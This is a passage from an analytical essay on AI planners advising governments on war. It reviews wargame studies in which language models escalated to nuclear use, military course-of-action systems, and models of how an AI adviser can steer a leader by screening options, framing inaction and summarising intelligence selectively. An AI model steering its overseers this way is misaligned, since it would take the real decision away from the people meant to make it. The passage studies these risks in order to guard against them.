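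Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a larger test with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

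In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Full strategic nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower nuclear option, and a random-accident rule in the game escalated it to full strategic war.

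GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against other models. With one, it won six of eight, and its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made it restrained, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint, but he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, training on human approval can make a model more restrained when the raters dislike aggression, but the effect may not last when the scenario changes. The games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

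Payne also found models using Fearon's logic in every game about a rising and a declining power, reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. However, the prompts had encouraged this by telling the rising state that this was its moment and warning the declining one that looking weak would speed up its decline.

The scoring also explains part of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. One scenario told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A model that escalated under these rules was often playing well. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how models act when the rules reward escalation than of what they would recommend otherwise.

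*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found much more restraint. The researchers asked eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of repeating Payne's games. They based the questions on 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

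Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Meta's Llama had the highest rate for conventional force, at 26%. Conventional force is the option closest to an ordinary decision to start a war, but some scenarios describe conflicts that have already begun, so the 26% doesn't measure how often Llama chose to start one.

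The gap between Payne's 95% and these low rates is smaller than it looks, because his figure counts whole games, in which two sides had many turns to cross a threshold, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Their questions also gave no points for escalating. When they told the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the nuclear rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country being advised made a larger difference, with an average nuclear rate of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

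The inconsistency of the answers may be the most worrying result for an approver. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An approver who sees one recommendation would not know that asking again might have produced a different one. Consistency does not guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

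None of these experiments tested a planner that a government has deployed. Jensen and colleagues note that a model in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the basic version. They had no human answers for comparison, so their rates cannot show whether the models are more warlike than human staff. In Payne's games, the models acted as heads of state with no cabinet or legislature to answer to. He also expected newer versions to replace these models soon.

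The tests also leave out the planner's main job, writing the options, because the researchers supplied the list in all of them. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, models that picked it tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. How aggressively a model chooses from a fixed list may not show whether it would think of a sensible no-force option on its own, or write one if asked. The simulations do show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another.

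### Could a planner make war less likely?

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of international relations, think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis. Their argument, which they summarize in the report by Erskine, starts from the security dilemma, in which each side arms out of fear and so frightens the other. Leaders need to recognize that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that their own actions may have caused that fear. Wheeler and Holmes suggest that AI could find signs of this that human analysts miss in historical and current data. Their examples are the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was cover for an attack.

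In the border crisis, such a system might show that the neighbour moved its troops a week after the leader's own army held manoeuvres. That timing would be a reason to doubt that an attack was coming, and it would suggest the no-force option of pulling back to see whether the neighbour does the same.

Wheeler and Holmes argue from theory and thought experiments, and they warn that relying too much on AI could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders build trust. Payne's games offer mixed evidence. In one, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the crisis as a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would invite challenges from other rivals. Recognizing an adversary's fear helps only if the planner's objective gives some weight to reducing it.

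Designers could make restraint one of a planner's goals. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examines ways of controlling escalation in a 14-day wargame in which countries choose from 27 actions each day. The experimenters used a smaller model without safety training because they expected it to escalate more often than the models most people use. That makes the test hard, but it covers only one model. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved any national aim apart from controlling escalation, so it can't show what they gave up for restraint.

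The harm that restraint can cause matters because a planner can be too cautious. In the border crisis, designers could make the planner more cautious by increasing *W*, the harm it assigns to a needless strike. If they made *W* nine times as large as *L*, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and the planner would advise waiting even when an attack was 85% likely. Somebody has to choose the ratio, and data about past wars can't settle how many foreign lives a government should risk to protect its own people.

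### Renic's objection to optimization

In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, the military ethicist Neil Renic (2026) doubts that better objectives would solve the problem. He focuses on the just war requirement that a war have a reasonable chance of success, because this seems like a question a machine could answer. He accepts that humans answer it badly. Leaders regularly overestimate their chances and underestimate the losses, and anger or fear can push them into wars they cannot win. A system without those emotions might do better.

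Renic objects that "success" has no fixed meaning, so there is no single probability for a machine to estimate. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, each with a different probability. Deciding which of these would justify the fighting is a moral and political judgment. He fears that a system which produces a percentage will lead officials to treat that judgment as a technical matter, and eventually to stop making it.

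He gives two examples from before such systems existed. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and neglected the history and politics that kept their opponents fighting. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory was never in doubt, and an AI system would probably have predicted it, but the country then collapsed. A planner that scored the intervention on its probability of military success would have scored it accurately without helping officials decide whether to intervene, because the score left out what would happen to the country afterwards.

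Renic also disagrees with Wheeler and Holmes about how people and machines would work together. He argues that the interface accustoms its users to certain patterns of action and may strengthen action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. His example is the goalkeeper who dives for a penalty when standing still might work better. He wants governments to deliberately keep some slack in the process so that people can weigh legal, political and moral considerations.

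Human staffs made the mistake in the Vietnam example without any AI, so the problem is not unique to AI planners. A written objective could even make such mistakes easier to catch, because an official can read it and ask what is missing, which is harder to do with a general's unspoken assumptions. But officials need access to the objective, and much of what a trained system optimizes comes from its training data and is not written down.

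### Why an error can go unnoticed

In most uses of AI, a bad objective eventually shows up in bad results, but this rarely happens with decisions to start a war. Müller and colleagues contrast advice on the resort to force with cryptography, where a failure can come to light because the enemy reads a message and acts on it. Once a government has gone to war, nobody can find out what would have happened if it had not. There are also few past cases to learn from. A war contains many decisions to use force but only one to begin it, and each new war usually involves a different enemy.

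Suppose the leader in the border crisis follows the planner's advice and strikes, and no invasion comes. The strike may have prevented an invasion, or none may have been coming, so nobody could tell from the outcome that the planner was using a threshold of 0.25 when the leader's was 0.5. If the developers then recorded the strike as a success and trained the next version on it, they would reinforce the error.

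A planner can therefore steer an approver towards war simply because its objective omits two-thirds of one cost and nobody notices. This requires no intent on the planner's part, and no sabotage or deception by anyone.

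## How the choice of options steers the decision

An AI planner with a faulty objective can steer a leader towards a needless war just by leaving the better courses of action out of the option set. Military staffs generate courses of action, screen out the unsuitable ones, compare and rank the rest, and present a few to the commander. An AI planner that takes over this work makes choices at every stage, and the approver normally sees only the options left at the end.

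### Generating and screening

Joint Publication 5-0, the main US doctrine on planning, tells planners to start from a mission statement and write courses of action that would accomplish the mission. Planners then discard any that fail one of five tests. A course of action must be adequate, meaning it would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. It must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, and acceptable, meaning the advantage gained justifies the cost and risk. It must also be distinguishable from the other options and complete, stating who will do what, when, where, why and how.

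Whether an option passes the test of adequacy depends on the wording of the mission. Suppose the leader in the invented border crisis can respond in six ways: disperse the army so that a surprise attack would do less damage, send the neighbour a private warning, blockade its ports (which international law treats as a use of force), carry out a limited strike on fuel and ammunition near the border, carry out a full strike, or do nothing. Dispersal and the warning both pass if the mission is to prevent an invasion, but only the strikes pass if it is to destroy the forces massing at the border. In the second case, a planner that discards the other options has applied the doctrine correctly.

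A preference for complete plans can also put diplomacy at a disadvantage. A strike plan is mostly units, weapons, routes and times, which a planner can draw from databases. A private warning depends on who delivers it and how the neighbour might reply. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), a primer on planning doctrine, concentrates on combatant commands, the large headquarters whose staffs draft US war plans. Those staffs know much more about aircraft and munitions than about what a foreign minister might accept in private, so a planner built on their data could probably complete the strike plan more easily than the warning.

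The doctrine does let planners prepare milder measures called "flexible deterrent options", which are diplomatic, economic, informational and military steps meant to discourage an adversary before fighting starts. An AI planner trained on the doctrine would therefore have examples to follow in writing a no-force option, if its instructions allowed one.

An early experiment illustrates how a planner's instructions can rule out an option. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system built at the US Army Research Laboratory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. A commander supplied a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of friendly and hostile units, and the system returned courses of action within seconds. Its prompt told the model to give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point on the map and fight anything it met on the way,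 or attack a particular enemy unit. The prompt also contained excerpts from doctrine that named three kinds of defensive task, but it offered no command for holding a position. The most restrained order the model could give was to send a unit to an empty part of the map.

Limiting the model to attacks was reasonable for the test, because the mission was to cross a river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective. It would not be reasonable for a planner advising on whether to fight, because a model that can output only attacks will propose attacks, however well it can analyze the alternatives.

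The prompt also required an overview of each course of action that explained why it was feasible, acceptable, suitable (the Army's word for adequate) and distinguishable from the others. The doctrine's drafters meant these criteria as tests that an option might fail, but in COA-GPT the same model that generated each option also wrote the argument that the option passed.

Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Working from text alone, COA-GPT beat the earlier AI methods on average, and its best version, after human feedback, came within 3.4% of an expert human player. It lost more of its own units than the other methods did, perhaps because it gave each unit a single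 order at the start and could not adjust it. The human feedback that improved the score consisted of two instructions about how to attack, both standardized for the experiment. One covered which aircraft to engage, and the other covered how to split the force and attack the artillery.

### Comparing, ranking and displaying

Staffs often compare the surviving options in a decision matrix. They score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results. Suppose a planner gives the limited strike 9 out of 10 for speed and 3 for avoiding a wider war, and gives dispersal 5 and 8. With equal weights, dispersal wins by 13 to 12. If the planner counts speed double, the strike wins by 21 to 18. The scores are the same in both cases, so an approver who checked every score would find nothing wrong.

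The joint doctrine warns planners that this comparison is subjective and that they should not treat it as mathematics. An approver who receives only a ranked list cannot tell what judgments went into it or how close the runner-up came.

How a system displays the options can add to the effect. In a fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine, a planning AI fills a commander's screen with unrequested, pre-drafted strike orders while another system warns her that delay is raising the risk to allied forces. Pre-drafting would matter in a real headquarters too, because an approver can sign a finished order at once, whereas an undeveloped idea needs hours of staff work before anyone could carry it out.

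Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, expects AI to shape what commanders see and "what options they consider feasible". It proposes that doctrine set different limits for systems that advise, systems that recommend and systems that orchestrate. That would help with systems that act, but it would do less to protect the range of options commanders are given, since a system that only advises may already have discarded the best one.

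### Machine-made options in the DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared machine-made options with human ones in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second experiment, DASH 2, tested the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The department rated the software about as accurate as people.

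Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave reporters a less flattering account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as not including the right sensor for the weather. He blamed them on the developers having had only two weeks to write the software, and he expected later versions to do better. His figures of ten and three don't match the official "30 times", so the two accounts must be counting options differently.

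In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, Henley reports that the tools in DASH 3 generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. If these figures hold up, an approver who relies on a human staff is often choosing from options half of which would not work.

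The comparison calls for caution because it sets the best machines against typical people, and the Air Force did not say how many options it had assessed or who had judged them. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organizers added closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% therefore can't show that developers had fixed weather-related errors, the general's example of what went wrong in DASH 2.

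Viability is also a limited standard, because a plan is viable if it would work, and a strike that works perfectly can still start a war that the approver had good reason to avoid. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, illustrated the value of more options with a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. Some courses of action in DASH 3 did not involve strikes, though, such as moving aircraft to other bases.

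The Pentagon has since moved from experiments to fielding. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) built with Palantir and Lumbra for its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Officials say in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that they are meant to recommend courses of action. The department stresses that the network doesn't select or strike targets on its own and promises rigorous testing.

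Agent Network matters here because the same chain of software reads the intelligence and writes the options. The announcement gives no detail on how many options a commander will see, how the agents choose them or whether anyone can look up the discarded ones. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

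Other armed forces have the same ambition. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a paper from South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, describes automated planning of this kind as essential to future warfare. All these projects concern fighting or preparing to fight. Nobody has published a test of machine-generated options for a head of government deciding whether to start fighting.

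### A menu of three

A simple model shows how the choice of options alone can affect the decision. The planner puts *k* of the possible options on a menu, and the approver chooses the one they value most. The planner describes every option accurately, and the approver makes no mistakes. In the border crisis, the leader's values and the planner's scores, both out of 100, might be as follows.

| Option | Leader's value | Planner's score |
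|---|---|---|
| Disperse forces | 80 | 40 |
| Private warning | 75 | 35 |
| Blockade | 55 | 60 |
| Limited strike | 50 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 10 |
| Full strike | 20 | 85 |

Suppose the planner shows the leader a full strike, a limited strike and doing nothing. The leader freely picks the limited strike, which is worth 50 points to the leader and is also the outcome the planner ranks highest. Dispersing forces, the best omitted option, is worth 80, so the menu leaves the leader 30 points worse off. The leader could refuse, but on this menu refusing means doing nothing, which is worth only 30.

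The planner can get the leader to choose a given option from a menu of *k* if the leader likes at least *k* − 1 other options less. The leader likes two options less than the limited strike, so the planner can get it chosen with a menu of up to three options. Here is the outcome when the planner chooses each menu according to its own scores.

| Options on the menu | Leader's choice | Leader's value | Planner's score |
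|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Limited strike | 50 | 90 |
| 4 | Blockade | 55 | 60 |
| 5 or 6 | Disperse forces | 80 | 40 |

Requiring the planner to offer three options would not help this leader, and a fourth option would add only five points. If three of the six options were instead chosen at random, the leader would average 73 points. Only one of the 20 possible three-option menus leads to the limited strike.

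A planner would produce this menu without trying to manipulate the leader if it listed its two highest-scoring options and added inaction as a baseline, as staffs commonly do. If it listed its three highest-scoring options instead, the leader would choose the blockade and lose 25 points. Most of the damage comes from the difference between the planner's scores and the leader's values, and very little comes from the planner choosing options strategically.

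The model makes the leader more passive than real leaders are, since a real leader would know that private warnings exist and could ask for one. But the leader would then be comparing a suggestion made in a meeting, without a worked-out plan, to strike plans that come with maps, timings and estimated losses. The model also assumes that the leader has settled values for all six options, but someone new to a crisis may form those values partly by reading the menu.

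### When refusing looks worse

Some planners may offer only one course of action. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed this kind of choice in public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters can accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level already set by law.

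Suppose voters want to spend $10 million on schools and dislike spending too much as strongly as spending too little. If the fallback is $6 million, they will accept anything up to $14 million, which is no further from what they want than the fallback is. If the fallback drops to $3 million, they will accept up to $17 million. When the fallback *q* is below the voters' ideal *m*, they will accept proposals up to 2*m* − *q*, so the worse the fallback looks, the more the proposer can get. In later work on school referendums in Oregon, Romer and Rosenthal found spending patterns that fitted this prediction.

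The same logic applies to the border crisis. A leader who must choose between one proposal and doing nothing, which is worth 30, will accept any proposal worth more than that. The leader would approve the limited strike but reject the full strike, which is worth 20. Now suppose the planner describes the consequences of inaction so bleakly that doing nothing appears to be worth 10. The leader would then approve the full strike too, although it is still worth only 20.

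An AI planner would have more control over the fallback than the school officials did. Oregon law fixed the fallback budget, and voters could look it up. In a crisis, the fallback is the planner's own forecast of what the adversary will do if nobody acts. The approver's protection is the ability to ask for another proposal, which takes time.

### Decoys and the middle option

In the menu model, the leader would choose the limited strike over inaction whether or not the full strike was on the list. Some psychologists and marketing researchers think that such an option can still affect the choice, because people judge options partly by comparing them with the others on the list.

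Joel Huber and colleagues reported the decoy effect in 1982. They asked students to choose between products such as cars, restaurants and beers, then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than the other. Adding the decoy raised the share of students who chose the first product by about nine percentage points on average. In a war plan, a limited strike could serve as a decoy for another limited strike that achieves at least as much with fewer losses.

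The compromise effect is people's tendency to favour a middle option. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky gave the best-known example in 1992. When they offered people two cameras, at $170 and $240, half chose each. When they added a third at $470, the share choosing the $240 camera rose to 57%, and the share choosing the cheapest fell to 22%. When the options are doing nothing, a limited strike and a full strike, the limited strike is the middle option, as the $240 camera was.

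The decoy effect has often failed to replicate in later tests. In 2014 Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that 11 of 91 attempts to produce it gave a reliable effect. The same year, Shane Frederick and colleagues found that it appeared when researchers described products by a few numbers but mostly vanished when people saw pictures or tried the product. Huber and colleagues replied that researchers shouldn't expect the effect when people already have strong preferences or don't notice that one option beats another. A 2016 meta-analysis by Nico Neumann and colleagues found stronger support for the compromise effect, though its size varied a good deal between studies.

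None of these experiments involved a leader deciding on war, so we can't assume that the nine-percentage-point effect found with beer would apply to air strikes. Leaders usually have strong preferences, which should weaken both effects. But a planner that reduces each course of action to estimated losses and a probability of success gives its approver the kind of numerical comparison in which researchers have found the decoy effect. The case against narrow menus doesn't depend on either effect, because the leader in the model loses 30 points without making any psychological error.

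Officials have long believed that the middle option is the one that gets chosen. In 2009, Barack Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. As Bob Woodward recounts in *Obama's Wars* (2010), the commander there, Stanley McChrystal, offered him about 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000. The military leadership wanted 40,000. Obama complained that they had really given him only one option, and he eventually sent 30,000.

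### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

In January 2020, President Trump chose a military option that his officers may have included only as a contrast to the others. A rocket attack in Iraq had killed an American contractor on 27 December 2019. The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that senior military officers then gave Trump a list of responses and did not expect him to choose the most extreme one, which was to kill Soleimani, the head of the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the same report, Pentagon officials have often given presidents improbable options to make the others look more palatable.

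Trump at first rejected killing Soleimani and instead ordered air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia. Days later he watched television reports of the militia's supporters attacking the US embassy in Baghdad, and changed his mind. The Times reported that Pentagon officials were stunned. A US drone killed Soleimani near Baghdad airport on 3 January.

The administration never conceded that the option was on the list as padding. It defended the killing as a deliberate decision to stop further attacks, and Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that leaving Soleimani to continue his plotting carried more risk than killing him. NBC News, citing five current and former officials, reported that Trump had authorized the killing seven months earlier on condition that Iranian aggression killed an American, and had kept the final approval for himself. If so, the officers may have listed the option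 because the president had already asked for it, rather than to provide a contrast with the others. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers can consider an option extreme and still have orders to prepare it.

Pompeo defended the killing by comparing it with inaction, although Trump had other responses available and had just used one of them. Romer and Rosenthal's model involves the same comparison with inaction, which makes almost any proposal look good.

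If the Times account is right, it also shows a danger that the menu model misses because it assumes the leader's values stay fixed. The option that Trump rejected on 28 December was still available when his mood changed, and by then officers had planned it in enough detail to carry it out. A planner that adds a full strike to make a limited one look moderate has also prepared a full strike that the leader may later choose. These accounts don't involve an AI system. US forces were already exchanging fire with Iranian-backed militias, but killing a senior officer of another state came much closer to starting a war than ordinary targeting does, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases that housed US troops.

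### Have human staffs not always done this?

Officials invented all these techniques long before AI planners existed. Henry Kissinger, who ran Richard Nixon's National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that bureaucracies like to give a president only one real option and put it in the middle. He joked that they would offer nuclear war, the existing policy or surrender.

Human staffs have also filtered options, so filtering itself cannot be the fault. An AI planner should be compared with real staffs rather than an ideal one. Human officers have careers, loyalties to their service and favourite weapons, and they sometimes hide options that would embarrass them. A machine might even filter more openly, because it could keep a complete record of every option it discarded and the score it gave each one, which no human staff does.

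But when a human staff drops an option, the officers who drafted it know it existed, and one of them may tell a colleague in another department, a legislator or a reporter. Kissinger could joke about the middle option because he had seen enough bureaucratic papers to recognize the trick. An AI planner can generate and discard hundreds of options in seconds without anybody reading them, and a record of them helps only if somebody knows what to look for.

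Copies of the same planner also lack the differences found between human staffs. If a foreign ministry, a defence ministry and an intelligence service all use the same planner, they will tend to omit the same options, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Erskine and Miller expect that rival agencies would each run their own systems, but this is reassuring only if those systems have different objectives and data as well as different owners.

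### Does AI widen the set?

Supporters of AI planning claim that it gives commanders more options. Ohlund describes a "rich solution space" in which machines explore many courses of action and people carry out only some. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that planners under stress easily overlook red teaming, in which someone plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses, and that AI agents can keep the adversary's point of view at the centre of planning.

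A tired staff at three in the morning may produce two versions of the plan it already had. An AI planner with the right instructions could write out a private warning, a proposal for mutual withdrawal and a plan for inspections in less time than the staff would need to find the right diplomat. Options that would otherwise have stayed vague would then reach the leader in as much detail as the strike plans.

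However, the published figures on speed and number don't show that this happens. The 300 or so solutions per problem in DASH 2 were all ways of destroying a target that people had already chosen. In the border crisis, a different kind of option helps the leader, whereas 300 versions of the limited strike would leave the leader at 50 points, or slightly more if one version was unusually good.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that people who got story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but that those stories resembled each other more than stories written without help. Planning a response to a crisis is a different task, and the language model they used is out of date. Still, each staff using an AI planner could get a better menu of options while the options across all staffs became less varied.

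A leader can read only a handful of plans, so the more options a planner generates, the more the result depends on the screening, which the leader does not see. Six options can form 20 different menus of three, and 300 can form about 4.5 million.

### What rivals on a staff supply

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy's advisers at first discussed mainly air strikes on the Soviet missiles. Over several days, some of them developed a naval blockade as an alternative. The advisers split into groups that wrote competing papers and criticized each other's, and Kennedy chose the blockade. The advisers differed without anyone planning it, because they worked for different departments, had different experience and disagreed about what mattered most.

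The political scientist Alexander George built a theory on cases like this one. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he argued that a president benefits from open competition between advisers, but only under certain conditions. No adviser can have a large advantage over the others in information, analytical help or influence. The president or a senior aide must take part to keep the competition fair, and there must be time for real debate. A single AI planner would undermine the first condition even if every adviser still took part, because they would all be relying on its material to make their arguments.

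The menu model gives a rough estimate of how much a rival to the planner helps the leader. Suppose the planner's menu is full strike, limited strike and doing nothing, and a diplomat who may add one option adds the private warning. The leader chooses it, and the loss falls from 30 points to 5. The diplomat only needs to have different preferences from the planner, and doesn't have to be impartial or even know what the leader wants. A second copy of the planner would instead add the blockade, the option it scores highest among those still missing, and the leader would gain only 5 points.

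A rival also has a motive to look for faults. An official who opposes a strike will check the estimate of civilian deaths because a mistake there would help their case. In Obama's Afghan review, Joe Biden, then vice-president, wanted a smaller commitment than the generals did. According to Woodward, General James Cartwright, the vice-chairman of the joint chiefs, helped prepare an option with about 20,000 troops, although the chairman, Mike Mullen, objected to presenting it. The option reached Obama because Biden and Cartwright were willing to annoy their colleagues.

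Asking one planner to argue with itself would not reproduce disagreement between institutions. Jensen and colleagues found that the same model often gave different answers to a repeated question, but those answers don't come from separate institutions, each with its own sources and something to lose. A human dissenter can also resign, testify or talk to the press, which gives the president a reason to listen.

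Rivalry among advisers does not guarantee restraint. Vance and Rubio both voiced doubts before the attack on Iran in February 2026, and Trump ordered it anyway. Advisers may also compete by proposing bolder action than their colleagues, and a president can treat dissent as a formality. James Thomson, who had worked in the Johnson White House, described in 1968 how officials there had "domesticated" critics of the Vietnam War. They treated George Ball, the under-secretary of state, as a devil's advocate whose objections everyone expected and politely heard. Ball made his case against a large ground war to Lyndon Johnson in July 1965, and a week later Johnson announced an increase in troops in Vietnam to 125,000.

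## How intelligence summaries steer the decision

Even an approver who sees a full range of options has to judge them using the intelligence summary's account of the adversary. In the border crisis, a leader who prefers dispersing the army to a limited strike when the estimated probability of attack is 0.3 might prefer the strike at 0.8. A diplomat would then achieve little by adding a private warning to the list of options.

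The summary can also affect which options the decision-maker is offered. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, imagine a system in which one group of models monitors sensors for departures from peacetime activity and another looks for anomalies in intelligence reports, media and transcripts. Their combined threat analysis goes to both the decision-maker and a third group of models, which suggests strategies. If the analysis is wrong, the strategies will fit the same error, and the decision-maker may take their consistency with the analysis as confirmation that it is right. Assaad and Williams know of no state that uses such a system to decide on the resort to force, except indirectly through AI in intelligence work.

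### What a one-page brief leaves out

Suppose the planner in the border crisis has forty source reports. The satellite images of field hospitals are two days old, and cloud hid the southern half of the border. A single linguist translated the only useful intercept. An informant who has been right once before expects an attack, while an analyst in the foreign ministry thinks the neighbour is holding its usual autumn exercise. The planner summarises all this as "The neighbour is preparing to attack. Imagery confirms field hospitals."

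The brief no longer mentions the age of the images, the reliance on a single translator, or the analyst's dissent. It also no longer mentions the gap in the data, so if it adds that nobody has seen ammunition moving south, the leader cannot tell whether clear satellite images showed none or clouds blocked the view.

A summary can easily leave out confidence because people confuse it with probability. An estimate of 0.5 may rest on twenty consistent sources or on a single unreliable one. In the second case, another day of reconnaissance could easily move the estimate to 0.2 or 0.8, so the leader has more to gain by waiting. A leader whose brief gives only the probability can't tell which case applies.

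Human drafters do this too. In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies produced an estimate of more than 90 pages on the country's weapons, in which the State Department's analysts disputed the case for a revived nuclear programme. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that drafters had removed caveats such as "we judge" from the public version, which made the claims look firmer. The Washington Post reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary of the classified text, so most of those who voted on the war apparently never saw the full argument for the dissent, though it was available to them.

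### Measured distortions in model summaries

Outsiders can't compare classified reports with the briefs made from them, so the best measurements come from summaries of scientific research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that 10 language models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes. A model could drop a quantity, so that a result about certain patients became one about patients in general. It could change the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one trial became what always happens. Or it could turn a finding into a recommendation.

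In one of the originals, researchers found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarized this by calling the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary is shorter and easier to read, but a doctor would have to open the original to notice that it omits the doses and the time limit.

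DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Experts had already summarized the full articles for a digest read by doctors, so Peters and Chin-Yee could also compare the models' summaries of those articles with the experts'. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in summaries by the three models in this comparison as in those by the experts. Summaries by the three versions of Claude they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the fault is not inherent in all language models.

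Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67% with that instruction, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. An official who asks a planner for accurate briefs could therefore make them less faithful without knowing it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test that explanation.

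These rates are weak evidence about current models, because the study included no models newer than March 2025. The experts who wrote for the digest were also unusually careful, and press officers might have done no better than the models. The study checked only whether a conclusion was broader than the original, not whether the broader conclusion was false.

The same changes would matter in a warning report, though. A model could turn "Three of the five brigades in view refuelled on Tuesday" into "the brigades are refuelling", and then into "forces should go on alert". In the older models, for which Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown, turning a description into a recommendation was rare. The most common change was dropping the quantity, which here would leave out the two brigades that had not refuelled.

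### Selective reporting and the careful approver

A planner can also mislead using only accurate statements. The report of field hospitals justifies raising the leader's probability to 0.5 only if the planner would also have reported finding none. Suppose instead that the planner checked five independent signs, each as informative as the hospitals, and reported one that pointed to an attack. Each sign has a 30% chance of appearing during an exercise, so the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, compared with nearly 100% before an attack. Finding at least one is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if an attack is coming, and the report should raise the leader's probability from 0.3 to about 0.34.

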